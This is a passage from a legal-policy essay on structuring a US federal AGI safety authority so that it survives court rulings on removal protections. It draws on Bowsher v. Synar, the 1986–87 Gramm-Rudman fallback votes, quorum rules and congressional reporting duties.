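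The fallback worked within a month. The Court ruled on 7 July 1986, and the House approved the cuts ten days later by 339 votes to 72 (Los Angeles Times, *House Reaffirms ’86 Spending Cutbacks High Court Rejected*). *Public Law 99-366* (1986) made them law on 31 July. President Reagan had put their value at $11.7 billion, according to the American Presidency Project.

It did not last. Congress now had to vote for painful cuts that were supposed to be automatic. According to Budget Counsel's *Public Law 100-119*, the loss of the automatic trigger and an estimated fiscal year 1988 deficit more than $50 billion above the target led to calls to revise the law. In September 1987 Congress restored the trigger, but it gave the final calculation, which it had once tried to assign to someone independent, to the President's own staff in the White House budget office. Three years later, congressional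 negotiators complained that this office had not always shown "complete objectivity", according to Budget Counsel's *Bowsher v. Synar*.

An AGI statute could use the same method for safety standards. If the members lost their protection, the authority could only propose standards, and Congress would have to vote on them by a deadline. This is the best-tested response, although *Bowsher* concerned Congress's power to dismiss an official, not a limit on the President's. It would keep new rules out of the President's sole control, but he could still veto them. The process would be far too slow for licensing individual models or stopping a dangerous one, and Congress might tire of voting and hand the work to the Commerce Department.

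### Giving the authority less to lose

Congress could also grant the authority narrower powers from the start, by writing the main prohibitions itself and leaving the authority to decide only whether a particular model breaks them. The President would then inherit less discretion if the protection failed, and Gorsuch's doctrines would be less of a threat. Congress could do this through ordinary legislation, without a new court ruling. The prohibitions may become outdated before Congress can agree to change them. Granting too little power is still safer than granting too much, because Congress can add a power later more easily than it can take one back from an unwilling President.

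Splitting testing from enforcement also limits the damage, because a ruling against the enforcer's protection need not affect testers in a separate body outside the executive branch. The enforcer could still ignore the testers, and no court has approved this arrangement for AI. Later Congresses would also have to resist giving the testers duties beyond testing. By 1986 the Comptroller General, whose main job was auditing, could also impose civil penalties under an energy law and sat on the board that oversaw loan guarantees for Chrysler.

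Procedural rules can make it harder for a President to use control of a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act. The Supreme Court enforced a rule of this kind in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), holding that two members of the NLRB could not decide cases when the statute required three. Under such a rule, a President who fired too many members of an AGI authority would be unable to use it. The effect on safety would depend on the default. If developers needed a licence to release a model, all releases would stop because the authority could not issue licences. If they could release models unless the authority objected, they could release any model while it lacked enough members to act.

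Reporting duties are the easiest safeguard to adopt. Congress could require the authority to send it every test result within a few days, along with the reasons for any decision to overrule the testers and a record of White House contacts about the case. Congress often requires reports from agencies, but the Justice Department has long objected to laws that make officials report before the President can review what they send. A court might therefore let the President see a report first, and classified results would reach only a few members of Congress. Even a complete report would not stop a release, so the reporting deadline should fall before the authority's approval takes effect, while Congress or a court still has time to act.
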